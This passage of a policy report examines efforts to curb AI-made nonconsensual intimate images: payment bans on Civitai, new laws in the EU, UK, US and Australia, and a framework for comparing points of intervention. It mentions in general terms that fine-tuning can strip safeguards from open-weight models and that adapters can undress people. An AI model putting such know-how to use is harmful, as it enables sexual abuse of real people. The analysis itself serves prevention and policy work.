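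| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People buying Buzz in a month | 29,500 (April 2025) | 13,800 (September 2025) |
| New models on Civitai for forbidden or restricted purposes | 451 (April 2025) | 446 (May 2025) |
| Pictures published on Civitai, first four days of the month | Average for March to June 2025 | 12% lower (July 2025) |
| Sexual images made of real people without consent | Unknown | Unknown |

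The number of people buying Buzz fell by 53%, which must have hurt Civitai, but nearly half as many people as before still bought it, even though this had become much less convenient. The figure doesn't measure how much each person spent. If the heaviest users were the most willing to learn to use cryptocurrency, income fell by less than half. Some of the missing buyers may also have stocked up in May, as Civitai had urged, or left because of the April rules.

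The figures of 451 and 446 come from Wang and colleagues, who conclude that the April rules had little effect on new uploads of this kind. Their comparison provides almost no evidence about whether the ban on real people worked, because that ban began only nine days before the end of May. The comparison also includes models with no connection to real people.

The 12% fall comes from a Civitai user's count in *Beyond the Peak* (2025). It covers only four days, one of them a US national holiday, and only pictures that people chose to publish. Someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague is unlikely to publish it on Civitai, before or after the ban.

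None of these figures covers pictures that people made at home. The ban could not affect adapters they already had, so its main effect should be on people who had not yet downloaded a model, and on likenesses that nobody had yet made. Researchers could test this by checking whether new likeness models appeared more slowly across all hubs and forums after May 2025. The rate would stay about the same if uploaders moved to other sites, but it should fall if they had made models partly for Civitai's audience and rankings.

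### When a cloud company or a web host leaves

Civitai had lost an important supplier before. OctoML ran the site's image generator on rented Amazon servers until December 2023. 404 Media then reported that OctoML executives knew their company was generating images for Civitai that might count as CSAM. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, OctoML added a filter to block sexual images, then ended the contract.

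Civitai told its users to complain to OctoML and looked for another supplier. Within days it announced that it had found a possible replacement and that sexual images could return as soon as the next day. On the day of the first article, Civitai had begun blocking prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms, and adding an automatic safeguard against sexual images of children. 404 Media found that the block still missed some celebrities. Since both measures came before OctoML left, they were probably due more to the publicity than to the withdrawal.

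Civitai took days to find a possible new cloud supplier in 2023, but about five months to restore card payments in 2025, and then only for a site without sexual content. Cloud suppliers are easier to replace because many companies rent out graphics chips and a customer can move its software from one to another. A merchant who changes payment processors still needs access to the same card networks.

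A model developer can also withdraw service. Stability AI's terms forbade sexually explicit content from 31 July 2025. Civitai announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it was therefore removing the company's core models from its generator. Civitai was a known business that Stability AI could sue, unlike a person running the models at home. Yet Civitai's notes from October 2026 list SDXL, a Stability AI model, among those in the generator, so the withdrawal was either partial or temporary. People may have stopped using the generator because of the withdrawal rather than the payment problems, which makes figures for the second half of 2025 harder to interpret.

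Losing a supplier can also close a site. In May 2025 the best-known website for sharing deepfake pornography shut down. The operators posted a notice that an essential service provider had permanently ended its service and that the site had lost data. They did not name the provider, so outsiders can't tell whether it acted on principle, under legal pressure or for another reason. The loss of data may have mattered as much as the loss of the provider, since a site with good backups could have moved to a new one.

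*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined how activity on other websites responded to events of this kind and found that it increased, though not on every site at the same time. The study attributes the difference in timing partly to what each site allowed users to do and how likely users thought enforcement was. The closure came within days of Congress passing the Take It Down Act, so their effects are hard to separate. But if either had sharply reduced demand, activity on the other sites should have fallen.

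The study also gives reasons to doubt that cutting off money would be effective. Many of the sites it covers are free, and people on one anonymous message board fulfil requests for fakes without any obvious payment. This fits the evidence from Civitai, where makers of celebrity models earned almost nothing in tips. Losing card payments threatens Civitai, which has staff and servers to pay for, much more than it threatens someone who makes likeness models as a hobby.

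### Evidence from spam and other trades

Much of the case for payment bans rests on research about junk email. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected three months of spam, traced the websites and hosting companies it led to, and made more than 100 purchases to see which banks received the money. A few banks processed payments for 95% of the medicines, fake luxury goods and software that the spam advertised.

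Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) places the three banks in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis. Spammers seldom changed banks because it was expensive. The finding suggested that action by a few banks could hurt the spam trade more than blocking thousands of web addresses. Virus Bulletin added that spammers had recovered from other serious setbacks and that much spam did not sell goods directly. The study had not yet tested what would happen if spammers lost access to these banks.

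*Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) examined the withdrawal of payment services in another trade. *Booters* are services that charge a fee to flood a website with traffic and knock it offline. Researchers worked with PayPal to identify accounts that booters used, and followed 23 of the more stable booters before and after PayPal acted. Most had serious trouble taking PayPal payments afterward. But the researchers had to keep finding new accounts, and the pressure pushed booters toward Bitcoin.

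*Understanding eWhoring* (2019) describes a fraud in which someone sells sexual pictures of another person while pretending to be that person. When PayPal closed accounts, the sellers moved to Amazon gift cards. They earned less as a result, although PayPal remained one of their most common payment methods. Civitai similarly survived but lost half its Buzz buyers.

These results probably apply best to nudify websites, which sell pictures and need a constant supply of new customers. A curious teenager may give up if a site accepts only cryptocurrency. However, most sites in the 2024 survey already took cryptocurrency, so many operators had adapted before any large campaign against them. No published study like *Click Trajectories* shows which banks receive nudify sites' card payments, so it is unclear whether a few banks or hundreds would have to act. Researchers could find out by making test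 purchases, without uploading a photograph of anyone.

The comparison works much less well for hubs and hobbyists. A spammer who couldn't charge for pills had no reason to send the spam, but someone can share an adapter for free, and each copy keeps working without further payment. Counterfeit handbags are also illegal wherever the trademark holder has rights, so a bank can close a counterfeiter's account without hurting anyone else. A hub like Civitai hosts origami styles and lawful pornography alongside abusive likeness models, so cutting off its card payments affects all its users.

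### Lawful adult content and the lack of an appeal

Payment companies have long refused many people who sell lawful sexual content. In 2023 Stripe's policy barred pornography, strip clubs and even dating services. Mike Stabile of the Free Speech Coalition, a trade group for the adult industry, told 404 Media that nearly a quarter of the adult workers and businesses in its survey had reported being banned by Stripe. Stripe was also processing payments at the time for Civitai and for Mage.Space, a hosted generator that let only paying subscribers make sexual images. 404 Media easily found sexual fakes of celebrities on Mage.Space, made without their consent, although the site's terms forbade them.

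*Safer Digital Intimacy For Sex Workers And Beyond* (2024) reports that payment apps freeze or close sex workers' accounts whether or not the work is legal, and that United States law does not require this. Banks may also close accounts and often keep the money. Stabile argues that such bans push people toward payment services that take a much larger share of their income.

The people affected often can't find out who made the decision. In July 2025 the games site Itch.io hid all its adult games from search to keep its payment contracts. Visa and Mastercard both denied ordering the site to remove particular games and said they allow lawful purchases. Stripe, which handled some of the site's payments, said one of its banking partners had objected. A game developer who wanted to appeal could have approached four companies, each of which could have said another was responsible. Civitai was in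 a similar position when its processor stopped serving it a day early without warning.

One argument for letting processors cut off sites is that a private company may choose its customers. That is reasonable when a refused customer can go elsewhere, but much weaker for card payments, where two networks dominate the market. Another argument is that victims need help quickly. A processor can cut off a nudify site in a day, while a lawsuit may take years and never reach an operator abroad. Hany Farid, who studies image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2023 that society should ask why payment and internet companies support and profit from these services. His question is hard to dismiss when a site's main product is fake nude images made from photographs of women. Such a site has little lawful business to lose, and its operator can appeal after the payments stop.

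A narrower rule is better for a general hub. Since 2021, Mastercard has required adult sites to verify the age and consent of everyone shown. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that the wording was vague and that sites with user uploads could not realistically comply. Compliance is easier for likeness adapters, which usually need only one consent check each. A processor could also give written reasons, allow time to fix a violation, and have appeals heard by someone who did not make the original decision. Advance notice would need an exception for likeness models, because Civitai's users copied such models during their notice period.

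Civitai's experience suggests that payment companies do not yet apply such a rule. Civitai says the January ultimatum covered all sexual content, most of which may have involved no real person. The company banned content depicting real people in May but still had no card payments in September. It regained them in October by putting sexual content on a different site. To satisfy Stripe, it also stopped people from using free Buzz to make sexual pictures, but they could still spend it on training adapters, which Civitai continued to class as safe for work. A rule based only on whether a picture is sexual would ban a drawing of two imaginary adults but allow an adapter trained on 20 ordinary portraits of a classmate.

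## Laws aimed at models, tools, hosts and images

Stripe's condition for Civitai depended on whether a picture was sexual, whereas legislators have mostly focused on whether the person in it consented. Different laws apply to the sites that show such pictures, the people who make or sell the tools, and the companies that supply them. Most of these laws are less than two years old, so courts have had little chance to interpret them.

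| Law | Who is bound | What makes them liable | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, United States (removal duty) | Sites and apps that host users' content | Leaving NCII up 48 hours after a valid request | $53,088 per violation | 19 May 2026 |
| AI Act, European Union (2026 amendment) | Suppliers and professional users of AI systems | Making NCII or CSAM on purpose, or supplying a system without adequate safeguards | €35 million or 7% of turnover | 2 December 2026 |
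| Crime and Policing Act 2026, United Kingdom | Individuals and companies | Making or distributing a nudification tool or a model optimised for CSAM | Prison (up to five years for CSAM models) | 29 June 2026, by one law firm's account |
| Act 827, Arkansas | Developers | Lacking reasonable safeguards | Civil suit by the state | 2025 |
| AB 621, California | Suppliers of deepfake pornography services | Knowingly facilitating or recklessly aiding them | $25,000 per violation, $50,000 with malice, if a prosecutor sues | 1 January 2026 |
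| Online safety standard, Australia | Model-sharing hubs, among others | Failing to act against CSAM and pro-terror material | A$49.5 million | December 2024 |

### Removing shared images

The first part of the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to knowingly publish NCII, whether genuine or AI-made, and took effect when the president signed the Act in May 2025, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for an image of an adult and three for one of a child. The second part gave platforms another year to set up a way for victims to request removal. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that this part covers almost any website, app or online service with a forum for users' content, and that platforms must remove duplicates as well as the original.

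The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty and has opened a website where people can report platforms that ignore requests (FTC, 2026). It has also sent warning letters to 12 companies that sell nudify tools, objecting that they give victims no way to request removal. FTC staff treat the sellers as covered platforms, probably because the Act's definition also includes services that regularly publish NCII or make it available.

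The letters put some pressure on the sellers. But a removal duty is a poor fit for a nudify site, because the site sends the finished picture to its customer and the person in it usually doesn't know there is anything to report. A company could comply with the letters by adding a request form and keep selling.

The duty is similarly limited when applied to hubs. A woman could use it to make a hub remove sexual sample pictures of her from an adapter's page, but the hub could apparently keep offering the adapter itself, because it is a file of numbers and not an image.

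Britain has also adopted a 48-hour removal rule, with personal criminal liability for people who fail to comply, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) criticises EU law for setting no fixed deadline and for relying on victims to find the images. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and report that one in six women members are "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. That figure includes search results whose content may have been deleted or may never have existed. They found live manipulated images of eight members, all women, or about 3% of the women in the Parliament. Another 22 members appeared on pages that put a link to a nudify app beside their portrait or biography. Rules for removing finished images don't cover such pages, because nobody has made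 the fake yet.

### The European ban on tools

The EU has gone further and banned some of the tools. The Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to European Parliament's *AI Act*. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to the AI Act. One covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that make CSAM. A supplier is liable if

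I or (F and not S)

where I means that making such material is the system's intended purpose, F means that it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification", and S means that the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. An openly marketed nudify app meets the first condition. A dual-use app or a general editing model can meet the second, whatever its description says.

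The regulation's preamble lists safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The standard can therefore become stricter as safeguards improve. Black Forest Labs has reported large reductions in sexual output from its open-weight models, so competitors without safeguards will find it harder to argue that such reductions are impossible.

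A system meant to make intimate images must also have a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown. Having the customer tick a box is unlikely to be enough, since it doesn't prove that the person in the picture consented.

The ban doesn't cover an app that only puts a woman in a bikini, or one that sharpens a stolen nude photograph without exposing more of her. For open-weight models, the most important uncertainty is what counts as a significant technical modification. Fine-tuning a filtered model can take less than an hour, and adding someone else's adapter takes much less. If either counts as significant, a developer need not make safeguards that survive it. Otherwise, hardly any open-weight image model has adequate safeguards today.

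The AI Act also distinguishes a *system*, which people can use, from a *model*, which needs other parts, such as an interface, to become a system. A hosted demo is clearly a system, but a bare file of weights may not be, and an adapter is even further from being one. The Commission's draft guidelines on the bans are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so the official interpretation was not final when the bans began.

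EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the bans and added them through the wrong process, since the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its prohibitions. A slower review might have settled some of these questions, but it would have left the apps lawful for longer.

### The first days of enforcement

On 2 December 2026, nine of the ten most visited nudify websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that all ten sites tested accepted an AI-generated portrait, eight started undressing it without payment and six showed a nude result for free. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) adds that the one site that seemed to be down was governed by Estonian law. This is consistent with the ban working best on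 operators inside the EU, but one site going offline could have many explanations.

One day is too short to judge a law. The test also could not prove a violation, because the woman in the portrait did not exist and the ban protects identifiable people. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either inspect how the sites process pictures or set up a legal way to test the sites with photographs donated by real people. The regulation already lets testers generate CSAM to check a system's compliance where national law permits it. A similar arrangement for images of adults should be easier, because volunteers can consent.

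The investigation also gives some of the first direct evidence of which models nudify sites use. At least two sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight family from Alibaba. The label could be wrong, and two sites are too few to generalize from, but this is better evidence than the general statements about open-source models that most earlier reports relied on.

The ten sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, out of more than 38 million worldwide. Even if every site blocked all EU visitors, about five in six visits would be unaffected.

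National authorities supervise most suppliers, while the Commission's AI Office handles systems built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X, and systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency is responsible and has received more than 40 new posts for its AI work, Koever (2026) reports in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*. Austria had not named an authority by the first day, according to a press release from its Green party (Grüne, 2026).

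The Commission also used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudify apps from spreading. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* describes these as requests for information, which are not yet accusations. The requests may matter more than the fines, because these companies have offices in the EU and many app operators do not.

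The fines are also smaller than the headlines suggest. If T is a company's worldwide annual turnover, the maximum is

large company: the higher of €35 million and 0.07 × T

small or medium-sized company: the lower of €35 million and 0.07 × T

as Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, points out. A small nudify business with a turnover of €6.5 million could therefore pay at most €455,000. That would still hurt, but it may cost the owner less than an order to close.

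### Britain's offences

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law in Britain on 29 April. It created an offence of making or distributing nudification tools, according to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and another for AI models optimised to create CSAM. The British government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that such models were not previously illegal in the UK, even though they often produce images of real children.

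Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June 2026 as the date the Act took effect. British governments often bring parts of an act into force separately, so individual offences may have started on other dates. Either way, police have had only a few months to investigate cases and bring them to trial.

Criminal law can reach a hobbyist who gives a tool away, because the offence doesn't depend on sales or turnover. Its weakness is that prosecutors must show what the tool is for. A fine-tune trained on abuse images is clearly optimised for CSAM. That is much harder to show for a base model that can draw both children and nudity, or for two ordinary adapters that produce illegal images only when a user combines them. The police could charge that user for the images, but the adapters' makers would probably have committed no offence.

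### Developers, suppliers and hubs

Arkansas's Act 827 lets the state sue developers whose image generators lacked reasonable safeguards, even if nobody sold a nudify app. For open-weight models, this raises the same question as the European test, which is whether safeguards count as reasonable if a short fine-tune removes them. A court could consider what the developer knew and what it could have done before release. A developer that had tested its model under fine-tuning would then have a better defence than one that hadn't, although the test might also produce evidence against it.

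California's AB 621 targets the companies that keep a nudify site running. It covers anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids the making or sharing of sexual deepfakes. If a prosecutor gives a company evidence that it is supplying a deepfake pornography service, and the company doesn't stop within 30 days, the law presumes the company is liable. Victims can also sue for up to $50,000, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice.

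This approach avoids having to find an anonymous operator. It also gives the supplier a warning, so a web host isn't liable for every customer it has failed to investigate. But the presumption applies only to services whose primary purpose is making such images. The operator of an app sold for face swaps can deny that it is meant primarily for making them, and most of the apps in the San Francisco letters to Apple and Google were sold for face swaps.

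Australia has the only rule here written specifically for hubs. Its standard has a category for "model distribution platforms" and led Hugging Face to change its terms worldwide. The effect on abuse is less certain because nobody has published counts from before and after the change.

In November 2025 the Australian regulator, eSafety, announced that a British company had withdrawn three nudify services from Australia after a formal warning. The services could continue elsewhere, and eSafety could apply this pressure only because it knew who ran them.

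### One editing model in three countries

Suppose a company in the United States releases an open-weight editing model. An anonymous user trains an adapter that makes the model better at undressing people, and shares it for free on a hub in Australia. An operator outside the EU combines the two in an app and sells the app in Germany, where a student uses it on a photograph of an adult classmate.

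The **developer's** liability depends on what the original model does. If the model undresses people on a plain request, as seven of the nine leading editing models on Hugging Face did, Arkansas could argue that the model lacked reasonable safeguards. The EU could reach the same conclusion if the release counts as a system on the European market. If the model does so only after somebody adds an adapter, the developer has a good defence under both Arkansas and EU law.

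The **anonymous modifier** is probably the most blameworthy person in the chain before the app's seller, and the hardest to hold liable. Koever writes that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result as a new system. But the AI Act's rules on supply mostly concern commercial activity, so they may not cover a free upload. The British offence fits the conduct better, but the modifier must have a sufficient connection to the UK. Under either law, the authorities must first identify the modifier.

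The **hub** has no duty under the Australian standard to remove this adapter, because the standard doesn't cover sexual images of adults. The European ban applies to those who place a system on the market, put it into service or use it, and a hub that only stores the file may do none of these. The Digital Services Act would require a hub serving the EU to act once it knows that a file is illegal, but it is unclear whether this file is illegal if the adapter is not an AI system. There may be nobody with a duty to delete the file, even though its purpose is obvious.

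If the adapter depicted children instead, the Australian standard would apply to the hub, and the modifier could face prosecution in Britain.

The app's seller is clearly liable under the European ban if the app advertises undressing. If it looks like an ordinary editor, the German regulator would have to show that abuse was foreseeable and the safeguards inadequate. A simple test could help show this. To collect a fine from an operator with no money or staff in Europe, the regulator would need help from the app store, the web host or the payment company. California could put pressure on the same companies, but only if the app had a sufficient connection to that state.

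The **student** is outside the European ban because the AI Act doesn't apply to purely personal use. An EU directive requires every member state to criminalise, by June 2027, making such a fake and sharing it publicly where this is likely to cause serious harm. The directive doesn't cover making a fake without sharing it, so whether that is a crime depends on each country's own law. In England and Wales, it has been an offence since February 2026. The classmate may never find out about the fake, and no law is likely to help her if she doesn't.

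If the student posts the picture on a platform that serves the United States, the Take It Down Act gives the person pictured the right to have it removed within 48 hours of requesting it. This is the simplest legal step in the case, but she can take it only after the harm has begun.

### Protected speech in the United States

American legislators have less freedom than European ones because the First Amendment protects most speech, including much sexual speech. The supreme courts of Vermont and Illinois have upheld laws against sharing genuine intimate photographs, largely because the photographs expose something private. A fake exposes no real body, so the case for banning it has to rely more on the harm to the victim's dignity, reputation and safety. That harm is serious, but courts have less experience treating it as a reason to restrict speech.

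Even CSAM laws can run into constitutional limits when the child is AI-generated. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-made images of children against a man accused of making them with Stable Diffusion. The judge relied on a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects the private possession of obscene material at home. Prosecutors appealed, and the charges of producing the images and sending them to a minor remained. Images of real, identifiable children have much weaker constitutional protection.

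Developers may also challenge laws against tools by arguing that publishing software or weights is a form of speech. A narrow law against selling a service that undresses real people in images without their consent has a reasonable chance of surviving that challenge. A law that made developers liable for anything people might do with an image model after modifying it would be much harder to defend, because the model has many lawful uses. Suppliers have another defence in Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. A web host sued under AB 621 could argue that Section 230 protects it.

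The removal duty creates a different risk for speech. A platform faces a penalty for leaving up an image it should have removed, but none for removing a lawful one. If a post is worth v dollars to a platform, and p is the chance that leaving it up leads to the full penalty, removal is cheaper when

p × 53,088 > v

For a post worth $5, this is true whenever p is above about 1 in 10,600. A cautious platform will therefore remove nearly everything that draws a complaint, including news photographs and adult performers' own work when the complaint is false. The Act requires the person complaining to state that they are acting in good faith, but it gives the person who posted the picture no formal way to appeal. Allowing appeals after removal would correct many mistakes without delaying removal for victims.

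### Rules that volunteers can't meet

A volunteer who runs an art forum may not look at it for a weekend, long enough to miss the 48-hour deadline, while a large platform can have staff on duty at all hours. The FTC sensibly suggests giving each request a reference number and sending victims updates, but this adds work for someone who moderates a forum in the evenings. A small site could reduce the risk of missing the deadline by automatically hiding a reported image until someone reviews it, but this would make false complaints more effective.

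Developers also have unequal resources. Black Forest Labs could hire an outside firm to test thousands of prompts, but a student who publishes an experimental model probably can't. Koever reports that AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, warned that holding open-source developers responsible for every conceivable misuse would hinder research and strengthen the few companies that already dominate the market.

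The European regulation partly addresses this by calling for safeguards that are reasonable for the particular system and by taking open-source release into account when it requires corrections. Its rules on fines are less lenient. The 7% limit applies to businesses, so a volunteer who falls under the ban but doesn't run a business would seem to face the flat maximum of €35 million, far more than a small nudify company would. A regulator would have to set a proportionate fine, which would surely be much lower, but few volunteers can afford a lawyer to explain this.

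Legislators could reduce the burden by listing a few inexpensive measures that suffice for a non-commercial release, such as filtering the training data with a public classifier and removing a model from its page after a credible report. Someone without a legal department would find such a list clearer than "state of the art". The list would need regular updates, and it should not protect anyone who publishes a model for the purpose of making NCII.

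## Which point of intervention reduces misuse most

Legislators, hubs, app stores and payment companies have all acted against abusive image tools, and most can point to a number that fell afterwards, such as adapters on a hub or customers buying credits. These counts measure different things, so they do not show which action worked best. Comparing the actions requires knowing how many fewer abusive images people make as a result of each.

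### A simple measure

For any one point on the path from weights to picture,

reduction = c × b × (1 − s)

Here c is the share of all misuse that passes through the point of intervention, b is the share of that misuse that the measure blocks, and s is the share of the blocked misuse that moves elsewhere. s rises when people who lose access find another app instead of giving up.

The numbers in these two cases are illustrations, not estimates:

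| | c | b | 1 − s | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hub bans likeness models | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| App stores remove nudify apps | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.14 |

The hub ban prevents 27% of all misuse and the store removals prevent 14%. But if the hub's users have an easy alternative, and 80% of the blocked misuse moves there instead of half, the ban prevents only 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 11%, less than the store removals. With the other numbers unchanged, the store removals prevent more than the ban once s for the hub exceeds about 0.74. Changing s for the stores alone can't reverse the original order, because even with no displacement the removals would prevent only 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%.

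The two reductions can't simply be added to get 41%, because some images pass through both points. An app from a store may run a model that its operator downloaded from a hub. Measures can also strengthen each other, because s depends on what else is available. After Civitai's ban, people re-uploaded some of its likeness models to Hugging Face. If both hubs had banned them in the same week, s would probably have been lower for each.

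### What anyone has measured

Nobody has published values of c, b and s for the same intervention. *From Celebrities to Anyone* provides the best evidence on c. It traced about 58% of the fully synthetic images on an anonymous board to Stable Diffusion and Flux. That is a rough value of c for those two families of weights among one group of hobbyists, and it is of little use for estimating c for apps.

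The same study, *From Celebrities to Anyone*, suggests that bans on likeness models have a low c. It found that 56% of the sexual fakes on the board, and 60% of the videos, showed people who were not celebrities. SDXL, the most common base for the adapters that users shared there, accounted for 36% of the celebrity images but only 18% of the others. Someone who wants a fake of a colleague seldom finds a ready-made adapter and can now work from a single photograph. A ban on likeness models therefore mainly protects famous women. The study presents the 56% as a shift from 4.7% in earlier research, but at least one of the sites in that research allowed only fakes of celebrities, so the two figures don't establish a trend.

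For b, hubs and stores can count the files or apps they remove, but not the images that people would have made with them.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* comes closest to measuring s. It covers the weeks after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act in April 2025 and the best-known deepfake site closed a week later. On three other sites, it compared the section for sexual fakes with a weighted mix of the same site's other pornographic sections. If yₜ is the number of posts in the fakes section in week t, and xⱼₜ the number in another section j, then

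gap = yₜ − Σⱼ wⱼ · xⱼₜ

The weights wⱼ make the mix follow the fakes section as closely as possible before the events. Afterwards, the fakes section on one site averaged 737 more posts a week than the mix predicted. A category for AI-generated images on another site had 103 more, and a board where people mostly request fakes had about 3,300 more. Two other categories showed no clear change.

These gaps can't be turned into a value of s. The closed site had collected 48,734 posts in about seven years, roughly 134 a week. One of the other sites alone gained more than five times that number. Unless the closed site had become far busier than its average, most of that gain must have come from something else, such as better tools. The rise on the site that gained also began in mid-March, before either event.

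### Six points compared

Without those numbers, any comparison depends on judgement. The entries below draw on the evidence for each point.

| Point | Coverage | Speed | Cost to lawful users | Durability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, before release | Every use of the new model, at home or in an app, but no older models | Slow, as people change models | Some loss of quality; harder fine-tuning | Under an hour against a skilled modifier, longer if few try | Laboratory tests; three generations of Stable Diffusion |
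| Hubs | New downloads, but not copies people already have | Days | Low for openly abusive files, higher for all models of real people | Weak while other hubs accept the files | Good counts of files, none of images |
| Hosted demos | Visitors who use the hub's computers | Days | Low if a filter checks each picture | Good while the filter runs | One audit, with no test of a remedy |
| Apps and websites | Customers without technical skill | Hours for a filter, months or years for a lawsuit | Low for nudify apps, higher for general editors | Weak when owners can reopen under a new name | Counts of sites and visits |
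| App stores | Phone users, including those whose app runs a closed model | Days | High if a popular editor disappears | Weak against disguised apps | Repeated tests of apps, none of total use |
| Payments | Paying customers, but not free users or hobbyists | Days | High for lawful adult content | Moderate, since some sites switch to cryptocurrency | Figures from Civitai; studies of other trades |

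Checking the finished picture looks like the best single measure for demos and apps. It works with whatever model the operator uses, leaves ordinary editing alone, and doesn't require anyone to guess what a file is for. But the operator has to be willing to run the check. Stores and payment companies seldom see the pictures, but they can refuse to serve an operator who doesn't run one. That would usually disrupt lawful users less than removing the whole app.

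None of this affects someone who runs a model at home.

### Why the weights come first

An app store can restore an app it removed by mistake, and a payment company can revise its rules as evidence comes in. A developer that withholds a model's weights for another month of testing can still publish them later, but it can't recall them once it has published them. Waiting has drawbacks for artists and researchers, and a later measure may prevent more abuse. But when c and s are this uncertain, it makes sense to take the most care with the irreversible decision.

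Safeguards in the weights also take time to have an effect. No misuse passes through the new model on the day of release, so c starts at zero. It grows only as people switch, and they switch if the new model can do something the old one can't. For weights, c is best understood as the share of future misuse that would have moved to the new model without the safeguard. That share was small for Stable Diffusion 2.0's filter, since the model's predecessor was still available. It was larger for video and photo editing, because the older image models were poor substitutes.

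### Who should be responsible

Platforms have tended to place responsibility on users. When Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating sexual images made with Grok, X referred to an earlier statement that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Hugging Face has reportedly cited gaps in other developers' safeguards. AlgorithmWatch's warning about the burden on open-source developers is also an argument for shifting more of that burden to the people who use or deploy a model.

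The best argument for this view is that the user chooses the victim. The same model can make an advertisement or a fake nude, and Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that a model needs nearly the same abilities to make consensual sexual images as to make NCII. Most American legislators seem to agree. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* examined 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found only five that explicitly target companies or others who supply the technology.

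Punishment deters users only if they expect to be caught. Medeiros and colleagues found that forum members knew about the new laws and often dismissed them, and that more than 95% of posts carried no persistent name. Many offenders are schoolchildren, who may not think about the law before they act.

Kamachee and colleagues put more responsibility on developers and hubs because there are few of them and many modifiers and apps depend on them. They want developers to filter, test and release models in stages, and hubs themselves to look for abusive models. They don't want to ban open weights, which they say support safety research and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Hawkins and colleagues similarly call the underlying models and the sites that host them the root cause of AI-made NCII. The argument is persuasive for home users but weaker for face-swap apps, which may not need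 a large open model.

In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Michelle Ding, Harini Suresh and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University sort the technologies involved into 11 categories with five roles: creation, distribution, discovery, infrastructure and payment. Their map includes search engines, training datasets and sign-in services, which are easy to miss in a debate about developers and users. They argue that isolated measures are hard to compare and that whatever they remove tends to be replaced. They want researchers to study how a change to one part affects the others, such as whether Civitai's ban reduced the number of apps in the stores. The map helps show where displaced misuse could go, but not how much misuse passes through each part, so a regulator with a small budget can't use it to decide where to start.

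### Whether new safeguards are pointless

Abusers already have capable models with weak safeguards. Some therefore see safeguards in the next model as pointless, since anyone the new model refuses can use an old one. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. If the argument is right, s is 1 in the formula.

Those who favor early intervention reply that extra effort makes some people give up. A determined offender will find another model, but a teenager acting on impulse may not. They also argue that early decisions by large companies shape what others build. Their example is LAION-5B, the image collection behind Stable Diffusion. Its makers published a version with known CSAM removed in August 2024, but people still use models trained on the original. This is a good reason to act early, but it also supports the other side because it shows how long an unsafe model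 can stay in use.

The main evidence for friction comes from online piracy. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Smith, which concluded that removing links to pirated works from search results raises legal sales by 11 to 14%. They also cite 2017 work by Danaher and others, which found that people turn more to legal sources when search engines rank piracy sites lower.

These findings show that a small obstacle can change behaviour even when the forbidden material is still available. But the studies measured purchases, and a rise in legal sales doesn't show how much piracy fell. People who want a film can buy it, but nobody can lawfully buy a fake nude of a classmate, so blocked users could be more likely to give up or more likely to keep looking. Because the obstacle in these studies was in a search engine, they support hiding abusive models and apps from search more directly than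 they support filtering training data.

Medeiros and colleagues found a closer example in promotional posts they collected from six Reddit forums. One nudify app was the most promoted until October 2025, when its owner changed the terms so that it could end its rewards scheme and cancel users' credits. Mentions of the app then fell sharply, and most of the rest were complaints about lost credits. Some users moved to other apps. The researchers counted mentions, so the number of fakes may have fallen by less, or not at all.

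Friction can also decrease over time. *From Celebrities to Anyone* describes a guide to Wan that cut the time needed to make a clip on a home computer from 50 minutes to five. One person worked out the method, and everyone who read the guide could then use it.

The claim that new safeguards are pointless is therefore too strong, because it is true only if every blocked user finds a substitute. How much these safeguards help is unknown, but they should help most when a new model can do something older ones can't, and least when it is only slightly better.

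### Grok

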